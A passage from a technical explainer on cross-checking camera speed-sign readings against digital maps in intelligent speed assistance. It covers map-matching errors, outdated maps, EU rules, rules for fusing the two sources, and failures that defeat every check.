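Software that picked the nearest road would choose the service road and return "disagrees" when the camera correctly read 120. If the camera read a 50 sign on the service road, the software would return "agrees", even though that sign does not apply to the car.

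Even the better method fails if the position error lasts. Each further position with the same error favours the service road by another factor of 1.5, and at the eighth the service road becomes the more likely road. Satellite errors tend to persist, for example while a row of buildings reflects the signal. At an exit, the method has less information to tell the roads apart from the start, because the slip road connects directly to the motorway and leaves it at a small angle.

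A cautious layer would therefore return "no data" unless one road has a high probability or all the plausible roads have the same limit.

New York City had this problem when it fitted about 500 of its vehicles with devices that stop the driver accelerating too far above the speed limit. The devices took the limit from a satellite position and a map, without a camera. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) report in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* that the devices occasionally applied the wrong limit where roads ran side by side or above one another. City staff had to draw corrected areas by hand. The separate tracking data used in the evaluation had a similar fault, sometimes assigning the lower limits of service roads to vehicles on the main road.

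Bi and colleagues measured how often several methods put a car on the correct road, first in Sweden and France and then among the elevated roads of Shanghai:

| Method | Sweden and France | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest road | 91.4% | 64.5% |
| Nearest road, with high-precision positioning | 95.1% | 78.1% |
| Distance, heading and connection | 97.6% | 75.4% |
| The same, with recognition of the surroundings | 98.0% | 90.4% |
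| Their full method, which also uses lane markings | 98.3% | 91.6% |

An elevated road and the street beneath it have nearly the same position and heading. The system can use the camera to tell them apart, because pedestrians, traffic lights and zebra crossings appear only on the street. But this makes the map check less independent of the camera, since a dirty lens could then spoil both the sign reading and the choice of road.

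### Limits per segment and individual signs

Some maps divide each road into segments and store a speed limit for every one. HERE, a map company, does this in its product for intelligent speed assistance, and includes limits that follow from a sign without a number, such as a town sign. A sign-level map instead stores each sign with its type and position. The two support different checks:

| What the layer wants to know | Segment map | Sign-level map |
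|---|---|---|
| Is 80 the limit beyond this sign? | Yes | Only if the sign is stored |
| Is there a stop sign here? | No | Yes |
| Is this reading a ghost sign? | Only if it differs from the stored limit | Yes, if the map is complete |
| Did the camera miss a sign? | Only where the limit changes | Yes |
| What is the limit in a side street without signs? | Yes | Only with extra rules |

A check against a map that stores the speed limit for each road segment would not catch a truck sticker misread as an 80 sign on a road with a limit of 80, but that error does no harm. A map that stores individual signs is harder to maintain, because it must be updated when a sign changes even if the limit stays the same.

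### When a sign is expected but not seen

A sign-level map also lets the layer test for missed signs, which none of the earlier checks can do. The layer lists the signs that should come into view and records any that produce no reading.

*Diff-Net* (2021) makes the comparison inside a neural network, which takes the camera image, the camera's position and the map as input. The network labels each object as correct, to be added to the map or to be deleted from it. The paper concentrates on traffic lights. A light that has moved produces one deletion and one addition. A 30 sign misread as an 80 would look similar, because the stored 30 would seem to be gone and an 80 would seem to have replaced it.

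When the camera doesn't detect a sign that is in the map, it has more often missed the sign than the sign has been removed. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a camera system on 39 speed limit signs in construction zones. The system found only 54 per cent of them and had the most trouble in fog and night-time rain, though it never misread a number.

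Suppose that one stored sign in 40 has really gone. If the camera misses 10 per cent of the signs that are still standing, the probability that an unseen sign has gone is

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.975 × 0.10) = 0.20.

If the camera misses 46 per cent of signs, as in the construction zones, the probability that the sign is gone is only 0.05 after one pass without a sighting. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, it rises to 0.96 after three such passes, provided that the misses are independent. They would not be independent if a hedge hid the sign, because the camera would then miss it on every pass.

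*Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) describes a small trial in which the software correctly detected the removal of four signs. In an area where nothing had changed, it reported 16 of 20 signs as unchanged but wrongly reported that a give-way sign had disappeared. A layer can avoid some of these errors by running the test only if the camera had a clear view and the car has passed the end of the search window.

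### How maps go out of date

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered its default speed limit on residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30 to 20 mph, according to DataMapWales. An older map in a car would have conflicted with correct readings of 20 all over the country. The Welsh Government said in a written answer (Senedd, *WQ95758*, 2025) that it passes such changes to navigation companies but has no control over when they update their maps. Garmin told the BBC (*20mph*) that it updated its street maps up to twice a year.

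Replacing every stored 30mph limit with 20mph would not have worked either, because about 3 per cent of the roads kept their old limit. In July 2024 the Welsh Government issued new guidance on which roads could return to 30mph, according to its *Introducing default 20mph speed limits*, so some entries needed changing twice.

The reform also affected signs that showed the correct limit. Repeater signs, the small signs that remind drivers of the limit, are no longer allowed on roads with the default limit, and the Welsh Government gave highway authorities until September 2024 to remove them. A removed repeater that is still listed in a sign-level map is expected but not seen, although the limit in a segment map is still correct.

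Signs also disappear through accidents and vandalism. Schäfer, Srinivas and Böttcher, in *Towards Local Dynamic Maps*, list both among the reasons sign databases are usually out of date.

Roadworks often finish before a map can include them. GPS Insight, a company that tracks vehicle fleets, lists construction zones as one cause of wrong speed limits in its data. It receives new limits every quarter and corrects reported errors within ten working days, so two-week roadworks could be over before the data is corrected.

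A variable electronic sign may show a different limit every few minutes. HERE stores the positions of these signs, so the check layer can look up where one should appear, but it should return "no data" for the speed limit unless it has a live source.

Limits that depend on the time of day cause a similar problem. The European Commission does not require an ISA system to account for the time of day when determining the national limit. The system may assume the most common condition, and a correct reading at other times will then differ from the assumed limit.

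### How often maps are wrong

Independent figures are scarce. *Perils of using speed zone data to assess real world compliance* (Chevalier, Clarke and colleagues, 2017) compared a commercial speed limit map of Australian roads with Google Maps. The commercial map gave some motorways limits of 50 or 60 km/h, which are typical of local roads, so cars driving normally appeared to be speeding heavily. After the researchers removed the worst-affected data, 6,412 of 6,960 recorded speeding events, or 92 per cent, were genuine. Limits that are too low create false speeding events and are therefore overrepresented among the recorded events, so the other 8 per cent is not the map's error rate.

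Nexar's *Maps vs. the ground truth in Phoenix, AZ* gives a more direct measure, although Nexar sells road data and benefits if other maps look poor. It compared recent camera images with the speed limits recorded by the city and by OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map. Between 3 and 6 per cent of the limits differed from the posted signs, and OpenStreetMap had no limit for 47 per cent. In Las Vegas, Nexar found that 2.5 per cent of street signs changed in a year. If the Phoenix figures are typical, a layer that rejected every reading that differed from the map would discard roughly one correct reading in 15 to 35.

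The Traveller Information Services Association (TISA), an industry body, has published guidance on judging such maps. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) uses precision and recall, and counts repeated signs with the same limit as one. Precision is the share of stored limits that are correct, and recall is the share of real limits that are stored correctly. If a route has 100 limits and the map has 90 of them right, 5 wrong and 5 missing, precision is 90/95, or 94.7 per cent, and recall is 90 per cent. In a check layer, a wrong entry can cause a false "disagrees", and a missing one returns "no data".

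The guideline also covers confidence labels for map data and the time an update takes to reach the car. A check layer could use the labels to give less weight to disagreements with doubtful entries. With 2.5 per cent of entries changing each year and one update a year, an average of 1.25 per cent are out of date. If each update is three months old when it arrives, the average rises to 1.9 per cent. HERE says in *Using M‑Values for Network‑Aware GIS Analytics* that it updates its connected speed limit layer daily, which would almost eliminate this error for changes that HERE knows about.

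### What EU law requires

Under the Commission's ISA rules, a manufacturer that relies on map data must offer updates at least once a year. As with the sign catalogue, these updates are free for the first seven years, and after that the manufacturer may charge for them. The system must remain reliable for at least 14 years. To count as reliable, it must determine the correct speed limit over at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test, and over at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road.

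The second seven years are a weak point. If an owner stops buying updates and 2.5 per cent of the map's entries change each year, about 16 per cent will be out of date by the end of that period.

Manufacturers must also assess whether their map data is sound enough throughout the EU. The rules do not require a detailed map, and one that shows the outlines of urban areas and the main motorways may be enough. Such a map could help an ISA system choose the national limit, but the check layer would find no data in it for most individual signs.

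Van der Laan and colleagues explain that, since January 2025, revised EU rules have also required public authorities to make speed limit data accessible through national access points, and service providers to use it once it is good enough. A 2026 European Commission report found that most member states still had significant work to do on making road data available.

### How fleets correct the map

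Cars that compare signs with a map can also report where the map is wrong. In the system described in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), when a car detects a change, the map operator's server sends a "job request" to every car that enters the area, asking for its sign detections. The server groups nearby detections of the same type and adds, moves or deletes signs on the map to match. Once the new map is good enough, the server sends it to all the cars and ends the request.

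The researchers, two of whom work at Renault, simulated between 5 and 50 cars on 1.2 km of city street with 33 signs. They assumed that the cameras miss 10 per cent of signs, identify 95 per cent of the detected signs correctly and have a false positive rate of 2 per cent. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. Beyond about 30 journeys, only the estimates of the signs' positions continued to improve.

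Thirty journeys take longer to collect on quiet roads. If 2 per cent of cars belong to the fleet, it takes a day and a half on a street with 1,000 cars a day and 15 days on a village road with 100.

With 50 cars, grouping detections first by type and then by position raised recall from 63.6 to 87.9 per cent, because cities often mount several signs on one post and the software would otherwise merge them.

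The simulation understates the problem of misreadings because it assigned a random wrong type to each one. If 30 cars each misread a sign 5 per cent of the time, they would produce one or two scattered errors, which the correct readings would easily outnumber. But mud on the sign could make all 30 cars report the same wrong number.

### When the map comes from cameras

If such a fleet's cameras misread a worn 30 sign as 80, the server stores 80 in the map. When the next car misreads the sign in the same way, its reading matches the map. The match adds no evidence, because both values come from the same fault.

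The problem extends beyond car fleets. Google Maps uses AI to read speed limits from Street View images, as Frank (2026) explains in *How Does Google Maps Know The Speed Limit*. The Street View image and the car's own image come from different cameras on different days, so mud or glare is less likely to affect both, but a sign with an unusual design could still mislead two similar classifiers.

A map maker can weaken the loop by recording the source of each entry. The check layer could then give more weight to agreement with an entry from an official speed limit order than to agreement with one from its own manufacturer's cameras. *Towards autonomous self-assessment of digital maps* (2014) supports mixing sources. It used radar, infrared images and ordinary camera images to find errors in a map's road geometry, and found that combining sensors that work on different principles helped greatly.

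### Cases A and B

The map's limit differs from the reading in both cases. In case A, the map gives 30 and the reading of 80 is false. In case B, the map still gives the old limit of 50 and the reading of 30 is correct.

In case A, a sign-level map would show a 30 sign exactly where the camera read 80, while in case B it would show no sign at that spot. That fits a misreading in A and a new sign in B, but it doesn't settle either case. A road crew could have replaced the 30 sign in case A with an 80, and the sign in case B could be a ghost sign.

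## Deciding what to do when camera and map disagree

When a camera reading differs from the map, at least one of them is wrong, and the check layer has to choose the value the car will use. A short calculation shows that the simple rule of always rejecting the reading could discard mostly correct readings.

### How often each source is right

Suppose the camera software gives the correct limit 97 per cent of the time and the map 92 per cent. Their errors are independent, and a wrong value is equally likely to be any of ten others. There are five possible outcomes:

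| Camera | Map | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.8924 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.97 × 0.08 = 0.0776 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.03 × 0.92 = 0.0276 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different value | 0.03 × 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.0022 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same value | 0.03 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.0002 |

The camera and map disagree in the middle three rows, which add up to 10.7 per cent of cases. In those cases, the camera is right 72 per cent of the time, the map 26 per cent and neither 2 per cent. When they agree, the value is right 99.97 per cent of the time.

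Out of 10,000 readings, a layer that rejected every reading that disagreed with the map would accept only two or three wrong ones, compared with 300 without the check. But it would also reject 1,074 readings, 776 of them correct. Agreement with the map is therefore strong evidence that a reading is right, but disagreement is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

If rain cuts the camera's accuracy to 90 per cent, the balance shifts towards the map, which is right in 54 per cent of disagreements, compared with 42 per cent for the camera. The 99.97 per cent figure holds only if the camera and map make independent errors, so it is too high for a map built from similar cameras.

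### Camera wins, map wins, lower value wins

A layer could always follow the camera or always follow the map. It could also take the lower of the two limits. If five of the ten wrong values lie above the true limit and five below, the three rules have these results when the sources disagree:

| Rule | Correct limit | Limit too high | Limit too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera wins | 72% | 14% | 14% |
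| Map wins | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Lower value wins | 49% | Under 1% | 51% |

A system that always follows the same source gets either case A or case B wrong. Only choosing the lower value gets both right, since it selects 30 over 80 in case A and 30 over 50 in case B.

Using the lower of the two values almost never lets the car go too fast, but it gives too low a limit in half of all disagreements, or at about one sign in 18. A motorway driver would get a limit of 30 if the camera read a sticker on a truck, and when a road's limit was raised, the car would keep using the old one until the next map update.

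### Three patented designs

Inventors have proposed more selective rules. Their patents describe designs and are not evidence that any car uses them.

Stenneth (2020), in *Method and system for handling misclassification of speed signs*, a patent owned by HERE, tests a reading against the speed of passing traffic. The idea is that drivers know the real limit and keep close to it, even when the camera software in their cars misreads a sign. If s is the reading, μ the average speed of cars at the sign over the last 24 hours and σ the standard deviation of those speeds, then

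z = |μ − s| / σ

weight = 1 − e^(−1/z)

reliability = 1 − (1 − 0.7 × weight)^0.9.

The full formula has two more factors, for the number of cars and for the type of vehicle. The example below sets both to 1. If the reliability is above a threshold, such as 0.3, the car uses the reading. Otherwise it uses the map's limit. With a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the cases come out as follows:

| Situation | Average speed | z | Reliability | Limit used |
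|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, reading 80 | 32 km/h | 9.6 | 0.06 | 30, from the map |
| Case B, traffic slows for the new sign | 35 km/h | 1.0 | 0.41 | 30, from the sign |
| Case B, traffic hardly slows | 48 km/h | 3.6 | 0.15 | 50, from the map |

The method stops the false 80, but it accepts the new 30 only if other drivers obey it. It also needs more than three observations, so it cannot help the first cars to pass a new sign. Stenneth suggests ignoring data from rush hours, construction and smaller roads, where speeds vary for other reasons, but this could exclude both the false 80 and the new 30. The formula also divides by σ, so a wide spread of speeds makes almost any sign look reliable.

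*Method and device for recognizing road signs*, a patent application by Niem and Ibele (2012), describes a system that uses whichever source is more reliable. The camera's reliability depends on conditions such as weather, vehicle speed, time of day and the number of lanes, and the map's depends on its age. The examples mostly concern a sign that appears in only one source. In good weather, the car ignores a stored sign that the camera does not detect, assuming the camera would have detected it if it were there. In bad weather with a recent map, the car shows the stored sign. If both sources are unreliable, the car shows a sign that appears in either one.

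When the camera and map give conflicting limits, this approach would follow the camera in clear weather and so accept its reading in both case A and case B. In fog with a recent map, it would reject both readings. The map's age does not separate the two cases either, because a recent map can still lack last week's roadworks. A layer would do better with a reliability figure for each map entry. Van de Sluis, Altgassen and Schackmann, in *Quality and Trust Indicators of Digital Road Infrastructure Data Are Essential*, argue that road data needs such indicators to be useful for speed assistance.

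The strictest design comes from the car parts supplier DENSO. *Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals* (Nagao and Kashani, 2020) describes a system meant to protect the car against hackers who tamper with its recognition software. The system compares each sign with four databases, which cover the physical appearance of signs, the signs stored for that location's satellite coordinates, the signs stored in the map, and local customs. The local customs database can include rules written by the developer, for example that no residential street has a limit above 25 mph. If the sign passes, the system looks up the vehicle's action in a table. If it fails, the system warns the driver of a possible attack and switches off autonomous functions until a technician has serviced the car.

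This stops the 80 in case A, but in case B a correctly read roadworks sign would send the car to the workshop. If the map has missing or outdated entries for 1.25 per cent of the signs on the road, a car that passes 100 different signs has a 72 per cent chance of at least one such shutdown.

Nagao and Kashani also describe a milder version that adds up the matches and compares the total with a threshold. If all matches count equally, the 30 in case B would score two out of four, for appearance and customs. The 80 in case A would score only one, for appearance, because it breaks the rule about residential streets. A threshold between one and two would separate the cases, although a low score would still trigger a shutdown.

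### Combining probabilities

A layer can also let the strength of the camera evidence count. Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, multiply two numbers for every possible sign and choose the sign with the highest product:

camera score for the sign × probability of that sign given the map.

The second number depends on the type of road and the stored limit. With 29 signs, 6 road types and 16 map values, there are 2,784 such probabilities, and estimating them would take hundreds of thousands of labelled road segments. Bahlmann and colleagues set them using rules for German roads instead. A sign gets a weight of 1 if it matches the map, 0 if its limit is higher than the map's or not allowed on that type of road, and 0.7 otherwise. They reason that the true limit differs from the stored one only at roadworks, where it is lower.

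In their example, the classifier scored an 80 sign on a motorway 0.50 for "60" and 0.45 for "80", probably because the digits were printed off-centre. The map had 80. Multiplying each score by its map weight gave 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 for 60 and 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 for 80, which corrected the error. A single example doesn't show how often the method helps.

The rules handle both cases. In case A, 80 gets a weight of 0 because it is above the map's 30, so its final score is 0 whatever its camera score. In case B, 30 scores 0.93 × 0.7 = 0.65, while 50 scores only 0.07 even if it gets all of the remaining camera score.

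But the weight of 0 is too rigid, because authorities sometimes raise limits and maps sometimes contain limits that are too low. *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location*, by Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues, describes a test drive in which the camera correctly read 110 on a motorway, but the navigation system gave 50 because its database marked the area as urban. The rule used by Bahlmann and colleagues would have discarded the 110.

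The result is also sensitive to the 0.7, which Bahlmann and colleagues chose by trial. If the map is right 92 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten other values, each of those values has a probability of 0.008. Dividing that by 0.92 gives a weight of about 0.009 instead of 0.7. The 30 in case B would then score 0.008 and lose to the map's 50.

### Leaving room for ignorance

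Lauffenburger and colleagues use belief theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, in which a source can assign part of its belief to "any limit" to express that it does not know. Suppose the camera puts 0.93 on its reading and 0.07 on "any limit", while the map puts 0.92 on its own limit and 0.08 on "any limit". Multiplying the compatible pairs gives

reading: 0.93 × 0.08 = 0.074

map's limit: 0.07 × 0.92 = 0.064

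any limit: 0.07 × 0.08 = 0.006.

The remaining 0.856 belongs to the impossible case in which both limits apply. The method discards it and scales up the other values so that they sum to 1, which gives the camera's reading 0.52 and the map's limit 0.45. Lauffenburger and colleagues accept a limit only if its value is above 0.6, so here the system would accept neither. If the map's reliability were 0.80, the camera's reading would get 0.73 and the system would accept it.

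In this simple form, cases A and B produce identical figures, so a car with an old map would accept the false 80 as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues add a list, for each stored limit, of the limits that are plausible if the map is wrong. The list for a stored 50 includes 30, but the list for a stored 30 contains only 50. The map therefore gives some support to the reading in case B and none to the reading in case A.

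Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai (2011), in *A complete system to determine the speed limit*, tested a similar method on four routes totalling 264 km. They measured the share of the distance with the correct limit, before and after they taught the camera software to recognise lane markings and the small plates that mark exit signs:

| Route | Map alone | Combined, before | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|
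| 1 | 81% | 67% | 86% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 69% | 60% | 74% |
| 4, sunny | 65% | 56% | 84% |
| 4, cloudy | 27% | Not tested | 87% |

Before the change, the camera and map together gave worse results than the map alone on every route, partly because the system applied exit signs to cars staying on the motorway. This is another reason to run the position checks first.

On the cloudy day, the map alone was right for 27 per cent of the distance and the camera alone for 17 per cent, so choosing between their answers could have been right for 44 per cent at most. The rest of the system's 87 per cent must have come from elsewhere, such as its memory of earlier limits or values that neither source ranked first.

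### The EU rule that signs come first

In a recital, or introductory statement, to its rules on intelligent speed assistance, the European Commission states that a numerical speed limit sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. A recital guides how authorities read the rules but is not binding by itself. The binding part also supports this priority by requiring a car to determine the limit from a clearly visible numerical sign no later than two seconds after passing it.

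The approval test checks this with at least three signs whose positions are not in the car's map, so a car that rejected every sign missing from its map would fail. The test's stated purpose is to ensure that the car recognises temporary signs at roadworks, which in effect makes it a version of case B.

There is still an argument for some kind of veto, because the recital gives precedence to the sign itself, and the camera can misread it. In case A, the sign shows 30 but the camera reads 80, so a layer that substitutes the map's 30 follows the sign better than the camera does. The European Commission also acknowledges that signs may be damaged or manipulated, and regards a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable design.

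However, the layer gets information about the sign only from the camera, and the map is least reliable at roadworks, where workers may be standing beside the traffic, so a veto on all disagreements would fail there. A veto only on readings above the map's limit would protect the workers, but it would still break the two-second rule wherever a new sign had raised the limit. The layer can require stronger evidence before accepting a higher limit, as long as a clear sign can supply that evidence in time.

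### After a rejection

After the layer rejects a reading, the car still needs a speed limit. Keeping the old limit is right if the reading was a ghost sign, because nothing on the road has changed, but it is usually wrong if a real sign is there and only the number is in doubt. In case A, the car would continue at 50 in a 30 zone.

The vehicle can instead hold the reading to give the camera more time. The system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* accepts a temporary limit only after it has tracked the sign for at least 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames a second) and read the same value in at least 80 per cent of them.

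Under the Commission's rules, the car must give the driver a special signal when the system has no limit because a sign is partly hidden, turned, missing or ambiguous. The car may also display an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark beside the number. If mud covers part of the sign in case A, the display could show "30?". A conflict with the map is not one of the listed reasons, so a manufacturer could not show "50?" in case B, where the new sign is clearly visible. Van der Laan and colleagues count assumed limits among the topics that the regulation does not define well enough. The duty to warn a speeding driver applies only when the limit is known, so a car showing "30?" need not warn a driver travelling at 50 km/h.

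Alerting the driver to every conflict would soon become annoying. With the accuracies assumed above, a driver who passes 50 signs would get about five alerts, and the camera would have been right in most of those cases.

These responses suit a driver aid, because the driver can look at the sign and overrule the display. The manufacturer can therefore favor the camera's reading over the map's more often and use the question mark when the sign is hard to read. In a car that steers and controls its speed under supervision, the driver can also check the sign and overrule the system, but may be paying less attention. UN rules for these systems require the car to continuously display the limit it has determined, according to van der Laan and colleagues.

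A car that drives itself cannot show a question mark and rely on a driver to resolve the conflict between camera and map. The European Commission allows speed assistance to switch off while an automated system controls the speed, so that system needs its own rule for conflicts. In a town, the natural choice is to take the lower limit and brake gently. On a motorway, needless slowing is more dangerous, so the car should require more evidence before it slows down.

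### Cases A and B

The lower-value rule handles both cases but slows the car too often. A better rule combines the map and the confidence score into one probability, then uses it to weigh the consequences of each action.

In both cases, the score favours the reading over the map's limit by 0.93 to 0.07, or 13.3 to 1. The map favours its own limit over the reading by 0.92 to 0.008, or 115 to 1. The probability that the reading is right is therefore

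13.3 / (13.3 + 115) = 0.10.

This is far below the average of 72 per cent because these readings have fairly low scores and all the remaining probability lies on the map's limit.

With the costs used earlier, obeying "80" in case A requires a probability of at least 0.952, so the layer rejects it. Even a score of 0.99 would raise the probability only to 0.46. Obeying "30" in case B requires only 0.091, so the layer narrowly accepts it. If the map's errors were spread unevenly, and a quarter of them were missing "30" signs at roadworks, the probability would rise to 0.22, widening the margin.

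A driver aid that weighted both kinds of error equally would accept a higher limit only if its probability was at least 0.5. It would still reject the 80 but would accept a clear sign that had raised the limit if the score was above about 0.991.

The table puts the checks in order for a car that controls its own speed:

| Check | Rule | Case A: reading 80 | Case B: reading 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Hold the reading until at least three of five labels agree | Passes | Passes |
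| Size and position | Reject an object that cannot be a sign for this road | Passes | Passes |
| Sign catalogue | Reject a sign that does not exist in the country | Passes | Passes |
| Map | Accept if it agrees. With no data, use the score alone. If it disagrees, combine it with the score | Disagrees (30), probability 0.10 | Disagrees (50), probability 0.10 |
| Action | Accept if the probability is high enough for the action | Needs 0.952, fails | Needs 0.091, passes |
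| Result | After a rejection, use the map's limit if a real sign is there, or keep the old limit if it was a ghost sign | Rejects 80, uses 30 | Accepts 30 |

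## Errors that pass every check

The complete layer stops the false 80 in case A and lets the correct 30 through in case B, but small changes to either case would make it fail. If a lorry hid the new 30 sign in case B, for example, the camera software would give no reading and the layer would have nothing to test. The map would still have a limit of 50, so the car would drive past the roadworks at 50 km/h without any check raising an alarm.

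### Signs the camera misses

Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues consider a miss rate of around 10 per cent typical of front cameras. Bad weather can make it much higher. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, tested an older detector that missed 25 per cent of the signs in ordinary Belgian street images, 50 per cent after they added artificial rain and 60 per cent in artificial fog. The detector discarded every candidate with a score below 0.5. Lowering that threshold would not have solved the problem, because the detector would have had to accept every candidate to get back to a 25 per cent miss rate in rain or fog.

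Rahman and colleagues instead trained a second network to find the signs a detector misses. When a detector misses a sign, its internal values are often still unusually high at that place in the image. The second network examines such places and raises an alarm if one resembles a missed sign. In ordinary images it found 80 per cent of the missed signs, and 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. Out of 100 signs in these images, the detector would miss 25 and the second network would find 20 of those, with about two false alarms. Out of 100 signs in fog, the detector would miss 60 and the second network would find 48, with about 15 false alarms.

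The 80 per cent appears to leave out signs that produced no raised values, such as those behind a lorry, so the real share is probably lower. The alarm also shows only that a sign is present, so the camera software still has to read it.

The map lookup can flag an expected sign that the camera missed, even if the sign left no trace in the image, but it works only for signs in the map. Suppose a car passes 950 permanent and 50 temporary signs, and the camera misses 10 per cent of each. If the map contains 97.5 per cent of the permanent signs and none of the temporary ones, the lookup can flag about 93 of the 95 missed permanent signs and none of the 5 missed temporary signs. Temporary signs are 5 per cent of the signs on this road but about 70 per cent of the unflagged misses.

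*Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) notes that a map prepared in advance cannot include temporary speed limits. A connected map can include some of them. HERE (2018) described a service that needed three messages from vehicles within 24 hours to update a speed limit, and that published changes, including temporary limits, once a day. On a busy road, that would shorten the map's delay to a day or two, but it would not help the first cars that reach the roadworks.

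Permanent limits have the same problem just after they change. HERE's *ISA data capture, accuracy, and processing* (2022) estimates that about 10 per cent of speed limits in the EU change each year, though HERE sells map updates and benefits from a high figure. If the map were updated once a year, on average 5 per cent of its limits would be out of date. If the camera missed a tenth of the new signs, the car would keep the old limit at one location in 200, with no conflicting camera reading.

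### Real signs that do not apply

Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, warns of errors from signs between the main road and an exit, signs on a nearby road and signs attached to another vehicle. The camera software may read all of these correctly, in which case the confidence score is high, the reading is the same from frame to frame and the sign is in the catalogue.

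Suppose a car on a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h passes a 60 sign at the start of an exit lane. The layer would treat this as case B, a clear reading below the map's limit. With the costs from case B, it would accept the 60 and slow the car in fast traffic. A manufacturer could account for this danger by requiring a probability of at least 0.5 on motorways. With the map accuracy assumed earlier, the layer would then accept the 60 only if its score was above about 0.991.

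That requirement would also block some real 60 signs at motorway roadworks. It would not block a very clear exit sign, because the score measures how certain the classifier is about the number, not whether the sign applies to the car's lane. Position checks remove some exit signs, but the stricter rule that Lazar and colleagues tried still accepted a third of the signs that did not apply.

Kia warns of errors when the driver often uses the turn signals in lanes next to an exit, or does not follow the navigation system's directions. This suggests that the car uses the turn signals and the planned route to help guess which road it will take. The guess will be wrong if the driver signals only to change lanes, or ignores the route and stays on the motorway.

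Nearby roads are not always in the map. Demuynck (2020), in *Driving safely with ADAS map speed limits*, gives the example of a petrol station beside a highway, where the camera can mistake the station's speed limit for the highway's. If the map doesn't include the road through the station, the layer can only compare the sign with the highway's limit, and the lower reading again looks like a new sign. Demuynck works for the map company TomTom, which sells maps as the remedy.

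The layer can accept a lorry limit as the limit for a car if the camera misses the small plate that restricts it to lorries. Honda lists small auxiliary signs among those its system may not recognise, and warns that plates about weather, time or vehicle type can lead to a wrong limit. If the camera reads an 80 sign but not its lorry plate, the reading passes the catalogue check because 80 signs also occur without plates. Some maps, such as TomTom's, store limits by vehicle type and would show a higher limit for cars, but the layer may still accept the 80 because it is the lower value.

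The motion and size checks catch most signs on other vehicles. A stricter rule that rejected every sign on a vehicle would cause false alarms at roadworks, where a maintenance lorry may carry a full-size sign that does apply.

### Faults that two checks share

A second check adds little if it fails on the same signs as the first. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of 1,000 wrong readings, the first lets through 100. The second then misses 10 of those if it fails independently of the first, but all 100 if it fails on the same signs.

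Most real cases lie in between. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe them with the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the checks always fail together. For two checks that each miss a share p,

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.10, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Share that both miss | Errors that survive, out of 1,000 |
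|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation was just over 0.7 when both networks learned from the same images. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs, while using a different network design made hardly any difference. The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident and about 0.25 for the least confident. A second network is therefore a poor safeguard against confident misreadings, which also pass a confidence threshold.

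These were simple images, and a camera and a map differ far more than two networks do, so their errors should be less correlated. But different technologies can still have correlated errors. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar can both overlook a stationary object because the software for each has trouble separating it from the background.

Proving that a correlation is low takes a lot of data. A manufacturer using Gottschalk and colleagues' method would need about 400 wrong readings to show with 95 per cent confidence that the correlation is below 0.1, and about 38,000 to show that it is below 0.01, even if the measured correlation was zero. A camera that misreads 3 per cent of signs would have to pass about 1.3 million signs to produce 38,000 errors.

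The satellite position is an obvious shared weakness in the check layer, because it can determine the country, and therefore the sign catalogue, as well as the road and the search window in the map. According to gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026), interference with satellite signals is increasing in northern Poland and around the Baltic. A device that receives a falsified signal keeps operating normally, but with the wrong position. In 2025, car-sharing apps showed cars from the Gdańsk area in the middle of a bay or on Russian territory.

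A gradual shift of a few hundred metres is harder to notice than a sudden jump to Russia, which is easy to detect because no car can drive that far in a second. If the shift placed the car in case A on a nearby road with a limit of 80, the false reading would match the map.

The map and the camera can also share a fault when the map maker relies on camera data. HERE, for example, uses signs detected by in-car cameras to validate and update its speed limits. If each car misreads 3 per cent of signs, independently and with ten equally likely wrong values, the chance that three cars report the same wrong limit is about one in four million. But the errors are no longer independent if they have a lasting cause, such as mud on a sign, and three matching reports could then put the wrong limit into the map. Volvo's EX30 uses speed limits from Google, some of them read from street images, for its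 speed assistance.

Traffic speeds provide an independent check on the speed limits in a map. If cars drive at about 30 km/h on a street where the map gives a limit of 80 km/h, HERE reviews the entry. Google looks for similar mismatches and checks them against official data and newer images. HERE also screens its database for abnormal values, such as a limit of 279 km/h, but that would not remove an incorrect limit of 80 km/h, because the value is plausible.

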